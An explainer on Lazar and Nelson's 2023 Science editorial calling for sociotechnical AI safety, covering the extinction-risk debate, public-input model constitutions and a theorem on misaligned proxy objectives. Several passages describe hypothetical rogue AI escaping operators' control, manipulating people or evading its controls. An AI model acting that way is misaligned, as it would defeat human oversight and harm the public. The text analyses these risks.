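# "AI safety on whose terms?": Seth Lazar and Alondra Nelson's 2023 editorial in Science

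## What did the editorial say, and what prompted it?

*AI safety on whose terms?* is a one-page editorial by the philosopher Seth Lazar and the sociologist Alondra Nelson, published in *Science* on 14 July 2023. It concerns AI safety, the research and policy that aim to prevent harm from artificial intelligence. Lazar and Nelson argued that the technical research then dominating the field could not answer critical questions about advanced AI, and that safety work needed a "sociotechnical" approach that also dealt with the people, institutions and incentives around the technology. The editorial came out four months into a heated public debate, in which prominent researchers had first demanded a pause in training the most powerful AI systems and then warned that AI might cause human extinction.

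### The authors

Lazar was professor of philosophy at the Australian National University (ANU), where he had founded the MINT Lab, a research group on the philosophy of AI and computing. In a 2022 essay, *Automatic Authorities*, he had already argued that companies and weakened states exercise new forms of power over people through automated systems. According to MINT Lab, he is now a professor at the Johns Hopkins University School of Government and Policy and keeps his chair at ANU.

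Nelson holds a chair at the Institute for Advanced Study, an independent research centre in Princeton, New Jersey. From 2021 to 2023 she worked in the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy, part of that time as acting director. She was also the architect of the Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights, a set of principles for protecting the public from harmful automated systems. According to the Institute's page *Alondra Nelson*, she argues in her scholarship that institutions shape science and technology from within, and that both are therefore answerable to public authority. Her White House job was an experiment in the same spirit, because the administration had turned a deputy directorship for science into one for "science and society". In Ghaziani's interview *Lead with Your Heart* (2024), she recalled thinking when she was first approached, "They don't put sociologists in the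 Office of Science and Technology Policy!"

### Safety, alignment and ethics

The dispute is partly about what "AI safety" covers. *Solutions for frontier AI safety* describes AI safety as a field that identifies, evaluates and mitigates harms from AI systems across their life cycle, but adds that no standards body or international organisation has yet provided a shared formal definition.

Much technical work in AI safety is called alignment, which means making an AI system pursue the goals, or follow the values, that its designers intend. One common method is reinforcement learning from human feedback. Researchers collect people's judgements of a model's answers, train a second model to predict those judgements, and use its predictions to adjust the first model towards answers that people would approve. Some alignment researchers look well beyond today's chatbots to the possibility of rogue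 AI, a system that acts autonomously against human interests and escapes human control. The worst outcome they consider is human extinction.

AI ethics is a different research community, concerned with fairness, accountability, transparency and the social harms that AI already causes. Its members study problems such as biased lending and the algorithmic surveillance of workers. Valenzuela and Harding (2024), in *Workshop on Sociotechnical AI Safety*, reported on a November 2023 meeting at Stanford that Lazar co-organised to bring the two communities together. At the meeting, Shazeda Ahmed, a researcher at the University of California, Los Angeles, described AI safety as a community with its own "terminology, source texts, and knowledge claims". She stressed its close ties to effective altruism, a movement that tries to work out how to do the most good with money and careers, and to longtermism,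 the view that the far future should weigh heavily in present decisions. Much AI safety research comes from company laboratories and from nonprofits that effective altruists fund. Participants cautioned that neither community is uniform, but Ahmed's description suggests whose terms the editorial's title might refer to.

People also disagree about who first used the term "AI safety". Albergotti wrote in *The risks of expanding the definition of 'AI safety'* (2024) that for most of the preceding decade, a small group worried about catastrophic risks used the term among themselves, while researchers on bias and surveillance thought of their own fields as separate. But Nelson told him that academic researchers and then companies' "trust and safety" teams had done the founding work, always with a broad idea of safety, and that the British government later tried to narrow it. Yet in the editorial's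 abstract, she and Lazar had called AI safety a "young research program" and contrasted it with trust and safety teams, which is close to Albergotti's usage. In July 2023, then, they considered the field narrow and wanted to widen it.

### March to July 2023

Two stories broke on 29 March 2023. One was an open letter, *Pause Giant AI Experiments* (2023), from the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that has long focused on existential risks from AI. The signatories asked all AI laboratories to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4, which OpenAI had released that month, for at least six months. They wanted governments to impose a moratorium if the laboratories did not act quickly. They warned of dangers ranging from propaganda and lost jobs to "loss of control of our civilization", and objected to leaving such decisions to "unelected tech leaders". They wanted laboratories and independent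 experts to spend the pause writing shared safety protocols, subject to outside audit. They also asked policymakers for new regulators, tracking of large computing resources, liability for harm and public money for "technical AI safety research". Signatories included Elon Musk, the Apple co-founder Steve Wozniak, the historian Yuval Harari and the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, whose institute, Mila, announced his support in *Yoshua Bengio joins hundreds of signatories in open letter*. The letter eventually gathered more than 31,000 signatures.

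The other story was a *Financial Times* roundup of cuts to technology companies' AI ethics teams. Bove (2023) went through the list in *Microsoft and Amazon have cut their AI ethics teams* and asked the companies for comment.

| Company | Reported cut | Company's answer |
|---|---|---|
| Meta | Responsible Innovation team of about two dozen, September 2022 | Most members had moved to product teams |
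| Twitter | Ethical AI team, November 2022 | None; Twitter had no active press office |
| Microsoft | The whole ethics and society team, amid about 10,000 job losses | "Hundreds" of staff still worked on AI ethics |
| Amazon | Ethical AI unit at its streaming service Twitch, March 2023 | No immediate reply |
| Google | An unspecified number of responsible AI jobs | The report was "inaccurate" |

Musk, who owned Twitter, had both signed the letter and dismissed an ethics team there. The newsletter Platformer obtained a leaked recording in which Microsoft executives told the ethics team that the chief executive, Satya Nadella, and the chief technology officer, Kevin Scott, were pressing the whole company to put OpenAI's technology into products as fast as possible.

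The cuts also reached trust and safety teams, which deal with abuse on online platforms, such as fraud and harassment. Nieman Lab (2023) relayed a CNBC report of 26 May that Meta, Amazon, Alphabet (Google's parent) and Twitter had all "drastically reduced" both these teams and their AI ethics teams to save money.

On 24 April 2023, the British government announced £100 million in start-up funding for the Foundation Model Taskforce, a body it had unveiled the month before (*Initial £100 million for expert taskforce*, 2023). Foundation models are large general-purpose AI systems, including the language models behind products such as ChatGPT. Ministers wanted the taskforce to work on safety, but also to build national capability, spread the use of AI in public services and help the economy grow.

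Extinction moved to the centre of the debate on 30 May, when the Center for AI Safety, a San Francisco nonprofit, released its one-sentence *Statement on AI Risk*: "Mitigating the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority alongside other ..." Bengio signed again, this time with Geoffrey Hinton, another pioneer of the methods behind current AI. The heads of the three leading laboratories also signed: Sam Altman of OpenAI, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Dario Amodei of Anthropic. So did Microsoft's Kevin Scott. Meta's leaders did not, as the organisers pointed out in their *AI Extinction Statement Press Release* (2023). The organisers called it "crucial" to address the damage that AI was already doing, and also asked for foresight about more advanced systems.

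The following week, on 7 June, the British government announced an international AI safety summit for the autumn. Its press release, *UK to host first global summit on Artificial Intelligence* (2023), cited the experts who had just compared AI with pandemics and nuclear weapons. Prime Minister Rishi Sunak had met Altman, Hassabis and Amodei in Downing Street in May, and the release included endorsements from Hassabis and Amodei. On 18 June the government appointed the technology investor Ian Hogarth to chair its Foundation Model Taskforce. Safety research ahead of the summit was now "a key focus", according to *Tech entrepreneur Ian Hogarth to lead UK’s AI Foundation Model Taskforce* (2023), and AI companies had promised the taskforce early or priority access to their models.

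### The argument, claim by claim

Lazar and Nelson responded to all this in a single page (volume 381, page 138). They begin the abstract by noting that the spread of large language models had caused excitement and concern, which had led many people to look to AI safety for answers. They then make four claims.

The first is about companies. Lazar and Nelson write that major AI firms are "purportedly investing heavily" in AI safety "even as they cut" the teams that deal with harms from current systems. The doubt implied by "purportedly" proved justified in at least one case. That same month, OpenAI promised a fifth of the computing power it had secured to its Superalignment team, which worked on controlling future AI systems more capable than people. Half a dozen people familiar with the team's work later told Fortune (2024) that it never received anything close to that share, and one said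 the company had never settled how to calculate it.

The companies that cut staff only partly overlapped with those that paid for safety research. Twitter and Meta made some of the best-documented cuts, but neither was a leading sponsor of research on extinction risk. OpenAI and Anthropic were leading sponsors, but neither appears in Bove's list or CNBC's. Microsoft best fits the description of a company that did both, along with Google if one accepts the reports that Google disputed. The layoffs also don't show that money moved from one kind of work to the other, because the companies were cutting costs everywhere. "Even as" means only that the layoffs and the safety funding happened at the same time, which is true.

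Lazar and Nelson turn next to governments, citing Britain's £100 million for its taskforce and its planned summit as evidence. By July this fairly described where the taskforce was heading, but £100 million is too high as a measure of spending on safety, because the government had first announced the money largely for adoption and growth.

Lazar and Nelson's third and central claim is that, while others are still setting research priorities, it is "already clear that the prevailing technical agenda for AI safety is inadequate". The abstract does not list the "critical questions" that this agenda leaves unanswered. Data & Society's *Why AI Safety Requires a Sociotechnical Approach* (2024), a reading list from a research institute that favours such approaches, puts the editorial first and names two: what accountability companies owe for the AI systems they develop, and how to govern a technology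 that may transform society. According to this summary, Lazar and Nelson also want safety work to consider broader social impacts and the values of "a diversity of stakeholders". Alignment research alone would not settle such matters, because a laboratory could succeed completely in making a model do what its designers intend, and the public would still have no say in what they intend and no remedy when the results are harmful.

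Albergotti quoted two sentences from the body of the editorial that give the reasoning behind this. Lazar and Nelson point to years of research on digital technologies that, "left unchecked", have served "power and profit at the expense of human rights, social justice, and democracy". They conclude: "Making advanced AI safe means understanding and mitigating risks to those values, too." The word "too" adds these values to what safety should protect without removing anything. This broader definition invites the obvious objection that damage to social justice, however serious, is a different kind of problem from an unsafe machine and belongs under another name.

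The abstract ends with the strongest claim: "Only a sociotechnical approach can truly limit current and potential dangers of advanced AI." Lazar's other statements point to a milder reading, that technical research is necessary but not sufficient. This is much easier to defend than what "only" might suggest by itself, that Lazar and Nelson saw little use in technical research. On his laboratory's website, in *Advocating for Sociotechnical AI Safety with Alondra Nelson in Science*, Lazar says the target is "a narrow technical approach" and the aim is more work that places AI's risks within the wider systems to which it belongs. In his opening remarks at the Stanford workshop, as Valenzuela and Harding report them, he asked for deep technical work together with an equally robust understanding of incentives and power.

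The editorial found readers. ANU's research portal, which files *AI safety on whose terms?* as a peer-reviewed letter, shows 74 citations.

### The editorial and the May essay

In the abstract, Lazar and Nelson criticise a technical agenda and say they want to limit "current and potential" dangers, which could include catastrophic ones. They do not use the word "extinction" there, and they do not say how likely catastrophic dangers are or how they should rank against present harms.

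Lazar had taken a position on that ranking six weeks earlier. On 30 May, the day of the Statement on AI Risk, he published *Is Avoiding Extinction from AI Really an Urgent Priority?* (2023) with Jeremy Howard of the AI research group fast.ai and the computer scientist Arvind Narayanan. They responded directly to the Statement, writing that they were "not convinced that mitigating this risk is a global priority" and that other risks from AI were as important and much more urgent. Nelson was not a co-author, and the editorial's abstract does not commit her to that view.

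Both texts are concerned with who holds power over AI, but a reader can accept either without the other. Someone who signed the Statement might well agree with the editorial, reasoning that commercial pressure and weak regulation make a company more likely to build a rogue AI. And a reader who thinks extinction is a remote worry might still expect engineers to fix most of today's harms with better data and tests.

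## What does a sociotechnical approach add to technical safety work?

Lazar and Nelson used the term "sociotechnical" for work that also considers the people and institutions around a technology. The term comes from coal mining. Chen and Metcalf (2024), in *A Sociotechnical Approach to AI Policy*, trace it to the Tavistock Institute, which a group of British sociologists founded after working for the military in the Second World War. One of its first clients, a mine owner, had brought in large cutting machines that should have raised output per worker, but unrest and slowdowns cancelled the gains. The miners had worked in small, stable teams that were paid by the weight of coal they dug. The machines broke up those teams and removed the pride and rivalry that had kept people working hard. The machines themselves worked, so engineers could have tested them for months without finding the problem.

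### The same model in two agencies

Suppose a welfare agency uses a model to detect fraudulent claims, and the model wrongly flags 1% of honest claimants. If the agency screens a million honest claimants, the model will flag 10,000 of them.

Suppose a flag sends the file to a caseworker, who checks it while payments continue. If caseworkers clear 95% of the 10,000 honest claimants who are flagged, the other 500 wrongly lose money. Now suppose a flag stops payment at once and leaves the claimant to appeal. All 10,000 lose their income for a time, some fall behind with the rent, and those who can't manage an appeal may never get the money back.

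The model is the same in both cases, so an engineer who tested it alone would report a 1% error rate either way, even though twenty times as many people lose money under automatic stops. Better engineering would still help, since halving the false-positive rate would halve the number of people wrongly flagged under either policy. But with automatic stops, 5,000 people would still lose their payments, ten times as many as under human review with the worse model. Human review can also fail, because caseworkers under pressure to close files may approve whatever the model flags. Whether they do depends on staffing, targets and training, which tests of the model don't measure.

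Chen and Metcalf describe real cases of this kind. At Duke University Hospital, a machine-learning system called SepsisWatch helps staff spot sepsis, an often deadly condition that is hard to diagnose. Its designers had thought about physicians, but nurses and technicians did most of the work of interpreting it, and the system succeeded because they adapted their routines to it. An app for home health aides, by contrast, made care worse. In 2016 US lawmakers required Medicaid-funded aides to log their locations and activities, partly to reduce fraud, but much of the aides' work does not divide into tasks that can be logged.

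A technical safety measure can also move harm from one group of people to another. OpenAI needed labelled examples of toxic language to build a filter for it, and hired an outsourcing firm in Kenya to produce them. The filter improved the chatbot's output, but as Chen and Metcalf point out, the company spared its users such material by exposing poorly paid workers to descriptions of sexual abuse and violence.

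### What happens to the things a goal leaves out

There is also a mathematical argument for looking beyond the model, and it comes from technical alignment research. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell (2021), in *Consequences of Misaligned AI*, imagine a designer who cares about a number of features of the world, L in all. She gives a machine a proxy, a stand-in goal that mentions only J of them, where J is smaller than L. Three assumptions set up the problem:

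- The designer's true utility, U, rises with every feature.
- Resources are limited, so at some point nobody can raise one feature without lowering another.
- Each feature has a floor, a lowest value that it can take.

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell first prove that if the machine settles into a final state, every feature missing from the proxy ends up at its minimum. If a missing feature were still above its minimum, the machine could lower it slightly and use the freed resources to raise a feature the proxy includes. That would raise the machine's score, so it would not have finished optimising.

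This need not be a disaster if the floor is tolerable. Their main theorem covers the cases where it is a disaster, and it requires two conditions. First, pushing the world far enough in any direction must lead to a state that is either impossible or bad for the designer. (Formally, the set of feasible states with utility of at least u must be compact, that is, closed and bounded, for every u.) Diminishing returns are the typical reason this holds. Second, at least one missing feature must have a low enough floor. For any level of utility, a sufficiently low floor guarantees that the machine will eventually push the designer below that level. This is true of every incomplete proxy and every method of optimisation. The guarantee would disappear if the designer could always swap one feature for another at a constant rate that she thought fair.

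Their example is a system that recommends posts. The designer values advertising revenue, good engagement, variety and the well-being of the community, and her utility is the sum of the four. Because users' attention is finite, the squares of the four values can add up to at most 100. The proxy covers only revenue and engagement. Suppose those two start at 3 each and the others at 6.4 each, for a total of 18.8. As the system shifts resources towards revenue and engagement, the total first rises, reaching 20 when all four values are 5. It then falls while the proxy score keeps rising. If no value can go below zero, the system ends with revenue and engagement at about 7.1 each, the other two at zero, and a total of 14.1. A company that checked only in the early phase would find that the proxy was working well.

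Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell also prove that technical measures can help. If the machine keeps every feature missing from the proxy constant, a suitably chosen proxy rises only when true utility does. True utility can also keep rising if the designer regularly stops the machine and rewrites the proxy around whatever matters most at that moment, provided the machine wastes nothing and changes the world slowly enough for her to react. But both remedies depend on a single designer who knows what she values and can see what is happening to it. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell left the problem of combining several people's preferences to future work.

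At the November 2023 workshop at Stanford, Hadfield-Menell, a computer scientist at MIT, extended the argument from one person to several. In Valenzuela and Harding's reconstruction, he replaced the single designer with many people who each care about a different feature, so leaving a feature out of the proxy means leaving out a person. The mathematics stays the same, so the people left out end up worse off than before, because the system takes resources from them to serve everyone else. Researchers had used the original argument to show why AI safety matters, and he used it to argue for letting more people into the field.

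Some of the audience doubted that the formal details fit real systems. The argument treats features as independent, so that a system can lower one person's while raising everyone else's, but real features often move together. A spam filter designed for office workers in London also blocks the same spam for other people. But it can perform badly in Yoruba without working any less well for the Londoners. The objection is therefore good where people have needs in common, but weak where the people left out need something that nobody else does.

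The argument also gives only limited support for public participation. A designer who knew what the excluded people cared about, and could measure it, could add it to the proxy without consulting them. And once the proxy covers everyone's concerns, somebody still has to decide how much weight to give each one.

### Asking the public for rules

Two projects presented at the workshop tried to consult people directly. *STELA*, a Google DeepMind study (Bergman, Marchal and colleagues, 2024), recruited 44 people from four historically marginalised groups in the United States: women, Latinos, African Americans and Southeast Asians. It held two 90-minute video focus groups for each community.

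The participants discussed specific conversations rather than abstract principles. Experts on hateful speech listed typical themes for each community. The researchers then used a language model to generate conversations on those themes and picked out the ambiguous ones. In one, a user from rural Southeast Asia asks about a scholarship, and the chatbot replies that after five years in industry the user is "no longer considered underprivileged". One participant wanted the chatbot to say that it could not tell and to refer the user to someone who could. Two researchers turned such comments into 38 rules, and outside experts checked the rules against the participants' comments.

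Bergman and colleagues then compared these rules with developers' rules for three chatbots: Anthropic's Claude, DeepMind's Sparrow and Meta's Llama 2. The percentages below give the share of each set that fell into three of their ten categories. A rule could fall into more than one category.

| Set of rules | Number of rules | Avoid harm | Be impartial | Be factual |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| STELA | 38 | 10.6% | 21.3% | 10.6% |
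| Claude | 57 | 30.5% | 0% | 2.4% |
| Sparrow | 23 | 37.5% | 4.2% | 8.3% |
| Llama 2 | 11 | 73.3% | 0% | 6.7% |

The focus groups put less weight than the developers did on banning harmful content, and more on balance and evidence. Human rights and existential risk, which both appear in Claude's rules, did not come up. This is weak evidence of what these communities think about either subject, because the researchers had built the conversations around hateful speech. Bergman and colleagues compared only the rules themselves, so their study does not show whether the new rules would change how a model behaves.

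In *Collective Constitutional AI*, Huang, Liao and colleagues (2024), from Anthropic and the nonprofit Collective Intelligence Project, trained a language model on principles drawn from a public consultation. They used Anthropic's "constitutional" method, in which a language model ranks possible answers according to a written list of principles. These rankings replace the human judgements used in reinforcement learning from human feedback. Anthropic's researchers had written the existing list. For the new one, Huang and colleagues consulted 1,002 American adults, a representative sample by age, gender, income and geography, except that they screened out people who had never heard of generative AI. Participants voted on statements about how a chatbot should behave and could add their own. They cast 38,252 votes, and 275 statements remained after moderation.

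Software sorted the participants into two opinion groups by how they had voted, and scored each statement by multiplying the estimated rates of agreement in the two groups. The researchers used this score, rather than total votes, to choose statements. A statement supported by 90% of one group and 80% of the other would score 0.72, just below the effective cut-off of 0.723. A statement with 95% support in one group and 50% in the other would score 0.475 and fail, even if the first group were much larger.

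About half the ideas in the public's constitution matched Anthropic's. The public put more emphasis on objectivity and on accessibility for people with disabilities. Huang and colleagues then trained two models that differed only in their constitutions. The public's model showed less social bias on all nine dimensions of a standard test, though Valenzuela and Harding call the differences relatively small. It did about as well as the other model at language understanding (72.3% against 72.4%) and school mathematics (85.6% against 85.2%). Huang and colleagues had no direct measure of how faithfully either model followed its constitution.

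The experiment shows that a developer can train on the public's rules with little or no loss of ability. It is harder to say whether the result is democratic. *Alignment as Jurisprudence* describes the experiment as encouraging but calls the process "a kind of rule by the majority". The scoring method reduces this problem but protects only groups that show up in the voting patterns, so a minority spread across both opinion groups gets no protection. The researchers also could not balance their sample by race because the survey company did not track it.

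Valenzuela and Harding report that workshop participants asked how far STELA could make a model's rules legitimate when a leading developer had run the study and its researchers had written the rules. The presenters accepted that it was unclear whether private companies should lead democratic projects at all. Other participants asked whether the white working class should have been one of the groups chosen. In the discussion of Collective Constitutional AI, participants noted that citizens can challenge a real constitution through lawsuits and civil disobedience, and asked what the equivalent would be for a chatbot's. According to the McCoy Family Center for Ethics in Society's *Toward a More Expansive Perspective on AI Safety*, consulting people at the last stage of training may come too late to remove biases the model picked up earlier.

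A small decision by Huang and colleagues illustrates the problem of control. Their moderators removed the statement "The AI should report illegal activity" because changing the constitution could not give the model the means to do so. Removing it made sense as engineering, but the public might expect a say in whether chatbots should report crimes. Huang and colleagues acknowledge that they did not cover organisational or governance decisions, and that their method could distract from work on them.

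Curtis, Iyer and colleagues, in *Research Agenda for Sociotechnical Approaches to AI Safety*, warn of "democracy washing" and want public deliberation to have real power over decisions about AI. *AI of the People, by the People, for the People* (2026) offers a way to check for this by looking at who takes part at which stage, which decisions are open to them, and how their input affects the outcome. In both projects, the developers' researchers chose the stage and the questions.

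### How much weight can "only" bear?

The milder reading of the editorial's "only", that technical work is necessary but not sufficient, fits how others use the term "sociotechnical". Chen and Metcalf, who quote the editorial's sentence, treat sociotechnical analysis as a complement to technical analysis. Curtis and colleagues include plainly technical projects in their agenda, such as interpretability, the study of how a model arrives at its outputs. On the milder reading, the editorial's claim holds for the benefits example. In *AI Alignment Is Neither Solvable nor Sufficient*, Großmann (2026) reaches a similar conclusion for a different reason: AI systems that are each aligned can still do harm collectively when they interact, so technical alignment should complement political and institutional measures rather than replace them.

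The claim would be false if "sociotechnical" meant the social side alone. An appeals procedure, for example, does not stop an attacker from extracting medical records from a model. Engineers have to fix that fault, and they can often do so without studying anyone's incentives. So even on the milder reading, the word "only" is too strong for particular faults, though it is reasonable for the dangers of advanced AI as a whole.

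The approach has another limit, which matters more for the question in the editorial's title. It can show how a system works in practice, but it can't settle who should be in charge. In the benefits example, it would reveal the damage that automatic stops do, but not how many wrongly stopped payments are acceptable in order to catch fraud, or whether ministers, judges or claimants should decide. Formal voting methods don't solve this because, as Curtis and colleagues observe, someone must first settle who gets a vote. *Relative Principals, Pluralistic Alignment, and the Structural Value Alignment Problem* (2026) criticises purely technical alignment for ignoring who sets the objectives, but also doubts that real institutions can ever have completely fair procedures, since some participants will always have more power, expertise and information.

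### Is legitimacy a question of safety?

Harding and Kirk-Giannini (2025), in *What Is AI Safety?*, give the most careful defence of a broad definition. Under their Safety Conception, research counts as AI safety if and only if it aims to prevent or reduce harms from developing and deploying AI, which includes work on both biased lending and rogue AI. They reject two narrower definitions, one that limits the field to catastrophes from future systems and one that treats it as a branch of safety engineering.

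Part of their argument is that much of the field's existing research, such as making models robust to attack, already applies to minor and catastrophic harms alike. A language model can produce both hate speech and bomb-making instructions because its training data contained such material. They also argue that a broad field would prevent more harm because it would judge every project on its merits, whereas a narrow one would automatically put some useful projects last. They want companies to stop running separate "ethics" and "safety" teams. They cite Lazar and Nelson among those who have proposed broadening the field.

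The argument about preventing harm assumes that a field can rank all its projects correctly, in which case any restriction would make it less effective. But funders and reviewers make mistakes, and specialists who concentrate on one danger may get further than they would in a field where all projects compete with each other. The argument from shared methods is safer because it does not depend on perfect ranking.

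The Safety Conception is broad, but it leaves out much of what concerned Lazar and Nelson. Harding and Kirk-Giannini write that questions about power and legitimacy are "not naturally posed in the language of harm reduction", and they cite Lazar's own work as an example. They add that accountability is chiefly about justice for people whom AI has harmed, though it can also help prevent harm. But they accept that a single piece of research can belong to several fields.

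A change to the benefits example shows why they draw the line there. Suppose the model never makes a mistake, so no honest claimant loses money, but a private supplier decides what counts as suspicious, changes the criteria without notice and is accountable to nobody. Claimants could reasonably object, but they would struggle to identify a harm that safety research could reduce. *Regulating for AI Legitimacy* (2026) accordingly treats legitimacy as a separate regulatory aim alongside alignment. It defines legitimacy as a widespread belief, among the people subject to a power, that those who hold it do so rightfully. This definition is too weak for the editorial's purpose, because a supplier could create that belief through good publicity and still be unaccountable.

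Lazar and Nelson lean toward treating the loss of a say over one's own government as a harm in itself when they count democracy among the values that safety should protect. But if every loss of political control is a safety problem, the supplier can offer fewer errors in exchange for less accountability and call the trade a gain in safety. The term "safety" fits the democratic concern well only where shutting people out leads to damage, as in Hadfield-Menell's argument. A regulator responsible only for safety could order the first agency to stop cutting off payments automatically, but it would have little basis for objecting to the supplier whose model makes no mistakes.

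## Should extinction risk come before present harms?

Lazar and colleagues argued in the May essay that a "global priority" must be urgent as well as important, and doubted that extinction from AI qualified. Defenders of the Statement on AI Risk replied to that essay within days, before the editorial was published.

### Rogue people and rogue machines

Lazar and Nelson start with the phrase "risks from AI", which they think implies an autonomous agent. They write that any harm such an agent might do is "far more likely at a much earlier stage" to come from a "rogue human" with AI's help. This is plausible, since a malicious person needs only a capable tool, whereas a rogue AI must also escape its operators' control.

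The Statement's defenders object that its signatories also worry about malicious people, and the research literature supports them on this point. *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (Swoboda, Uuk and colleagues, 2025) describes two routes to extinction that researchers discuss. The first is accidents and misuse, such as a small group using AI to make a biological weapon. The second is AI systems that pursue goals of their own.

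Swoboda and colleagues examine an argument that guarding against bad or careless people would make separate work on rogue AI unnecessary. It holds that human failings are a necessary part of any AI catastrophe and that we have good reason to curb them anyway, so extreme scenarios need few resources of their own. They think the conclusion doesn't follow, because people may have to study the extreme scenarios to learn which failings matter. For example, background checks might stop a terrorist from using a powerful model, but they wouldn't stop a model from misbehaving for an honest operator. The May essay is more moderate than the argument they reject, since it accepts that extreme risks belong in the conversation and objects only to letting them dominate it.

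### Who gains from the warning?

Lazar and colleagues also distrust some of the people warning about extinction. They think the greatest risks from technology have come from people who used it to accumulate power and wealth, and that the company heads who signed the Statement were ideally placed to do the same. The rules these leaders wanted for future rogue AI would "further cement their power". For instance, an established laboratory could easily afford a costly licence for training large models, but the expense could shut out a newcomer.

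The reply is that many signatories had nothing to gain. Hinton had just given up a prominent job at Google to speak out about the dangers of AI. Bengio and Stuart Russell, another leading AI researcher, had spent their careers building a field they now wanted to restrain. Some company leaders had also been worried for years. Shane Legg, a co-founder of DeepMind, had written about the danger in his doctoral thesis. It would also be strange for a company to market its product by telling customers it might kill everyone.

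This is a good answer to a charge of bad faith, but it doesn't answer the point about power. A sincere person can propose a rule that happens to protect his own company, and Hinton's independence is no evidence of what a rule that Altman wants would do. Still, a rule may be worth having even if it helps large companies, provided the danger is real and no fairer rule would work as well.

### When is a distant danger urgent?

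The essay depends most on its argument about timing. Lazar and colleagues believed that most signatories thought runaway AI was "a way off yet" and would require a major scientific advance that nobody could anticipate. Existing systems, they argued, were already causing concentrated harm and were sure to worsen inequality and, in the wrong hands, to undermine freedom. People could work on these problems immediately. They also asked why anyone should trust us to handle future AI if we won't do the hard work of handling the AI we have.

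One reply is that extinction is irreversible, whereas a society can recover from inequality, so even a small chance of extinction deserves serious effort. *Big bang, low bar*, a response to a *Nature* editorial that had told readers to stop talking about AI doomsday, sums up in its title the principle that the worse a possible outcome is, the less likely it needs to be before we prepare for it. The chance may not be tiny, either. In one survey of machine-learning researchers, the median respondent put it at 5% that human-level AI would lead to an outcome such as extinction.

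Extinction is irreversible, but where the next pound or hour should go also depends on whether anyone knows how to reduce the danger. Some of the harms on the essay's list could also be permanent. Swoboda and colleagues point out that philosophers often count an unrecoverable dystopia as an existential catastrophe. Rule by a government that used AI surveillance to make itself impossible to remove might be one.

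The other reply disputes the timing. In 2023 Hassabis thought that AI with general human abilities might arrive within a decade, and Hinton said within 20 years. Experts disagreed then and still did two years later. One respondent in *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025) worried that people would rule out catastrophe as impossible, while another was more concerned about "evil corporations using AI in unethical ways".

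The Statement's defenders add that a hard problem needs an early start. If runaway AI is 20 years away and learning to control it takes 25, the work is already late, however remote the danger feels. The essay's best answer is that nobody can do much useful work on a machine whose design nobody can foresee, which is why Lazar and Nelson would rather concentrate on existing systems and "their immediate successors". Much of the dispute about urgency therefore depends on how well research on today's models will apply to later ones.

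### Why not just stop?

Lazar and colleagues also argued that if the company heads among the signatories believed existing systems or their immediate successors might kill everyone, they should shut down their data centres at once and hand everything over to governments. If they didn't believe this, the argument went, the threat was not as pressing as they implied.

The Statement's defenders answer that one company stopping alone would not end the race, because a less careful rival would take the lead. They compare this to the prisoner's dilemma, in which each side does better by continuing, whatever the other does, though both would be better off if both stopped. They therefore want governments to coordinate through a body like the International Atomic Energy Agency. The same reasoning was still current in July 2026, when Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety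 slowdown* (2026) described growing agreement among AI developers that a slowdown might soon be necessary but that no laboratory could risk slowing down alone.

This answer depends on the laboratory being more careful than its rivals, as some invented numbers show. Suppose a laboratory puts the risk of catastrophe at 10% if it leads the race, 15% if a careless rival leads, and 2% if everyone stops. On these estimates, it should carry on while calling for a joint halt, and it isn't hypocritical to do both. But every laboratory can believe that it is the careful one. If the risk is 10% whoever leads, a laboratory that stops alone doesn't make the world less safe, and its only loss is commercial.

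### Institutions and majorities

Instead of predictions, Lazar and colleagues want institutions that reduce existing risks and leave society better prepared for new ones. They would give more influence to groups that had warned about AI's social harms for years but received less attention. Some institutions could address both existing and new risks. An inspector with the power to examine a company's records, for example, can look for discrimination or for signs that a model is evading its controls. But Swoboda and colleagues note that priorities can conflict. Removing biased and toxic material from training data helps with present harms, but on some accounts of existential risk it would do nothing to prevent catastrophe. They also warn that humanity may get only one chance to respond correctly to a superintelligent system, which far exceeds people at almost every intellectual task. In that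 case, an institution that learns from its mistakes would be less useful.

The essay's last argument is about consent. Lazar and colleagues write that consulting people on the rules for "god-like AI" is not enough, because we must also ask whether there is "anywhere, a democratic majority for creating such systems at all". Many people who fear extinction would welcome that question. Swoboda and colleagues discuss a related argument, which they trace to the psychologist Steven Pinker among others, that humanity can avoid a dangerous superintelligence by choosing not to build one. They doubt that checkpoints would work once such a system exists, because it might manipulate people or find its own resources. They take the choice beforehand more seriously, and treat the 2023 pause letter as an attempt to make it. Coordination is again the obstacle, since a majority in one country can't bind a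 laboratory in another.

### A researcher who holds both views

David Krueger, an AI researcher who fears human extinction, agrees with much of the editorial. In his December 2023 talk *Sociotechnical AI safety*, he said that AI safety, by which he meant reducing the risk of human extinction, is "not purely a technical problem".

His main reason is economic. Suppose a company can earn a billion dollars from a system with a one-in-a-million chance of killing everyone. With eight billion people alive, that risk equals an average of 8,000 deaths, but the company keeps the money while nearly all the risk falls on others. Safety is therefore a common good, and companies will spend too little on it. Safety also takes time. An organisation that keeps people in charge may spend weeks discussing a result before it acts, while a rival that lets its AI systems decide can act in milliseconds.

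Krueger argued that better alignment could make matters worse for a while. Nobody wants to deploy a badly aligned system, because it isn't useful. A partly aligned system is useful in many ways but not trustworthy, so companies have a strong incentive to release it. Perfect alignment wouldn't solve the problem either. If developers controlled AI, a few people would hold extreme power, and if every user controlled it, the result might look like anarchy. He wanted far more research that supports governance, and said that the AI ethics community had much of the relevant expertise but that almost nobody in his own community understood it.

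### Does talk of extinction distract people?

Many critics of the extinction-risk framing also claim that attention to extinction takes concern or resources away from present harms. Swoboda and colleagues break this distraction claim into steps. Talk of existential risk is supposed to increase hype and investment, give more influence to technology executives who favour self-regulation, let companies set the terms of public debate about the future, and lead politicians to legislate for future systems. These effects are then supposed to draw effort away from present harms.

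They find little support for these claims. Investment in generative AI grew almost eightfold in a year, to $25.2 billion, but the success of ChatGPT explains that better than talk of doom does. Executives already had influence because their companies were rich, and industries such as tobacco have usually played down the risks of their products. Politicians had also addressed present harms. California's governor signed bills on deepfakes and vetoed one about catastrophic risks from the largest models, and President Biden's 2023 order on AI covered bias, fraud and lost jobs.

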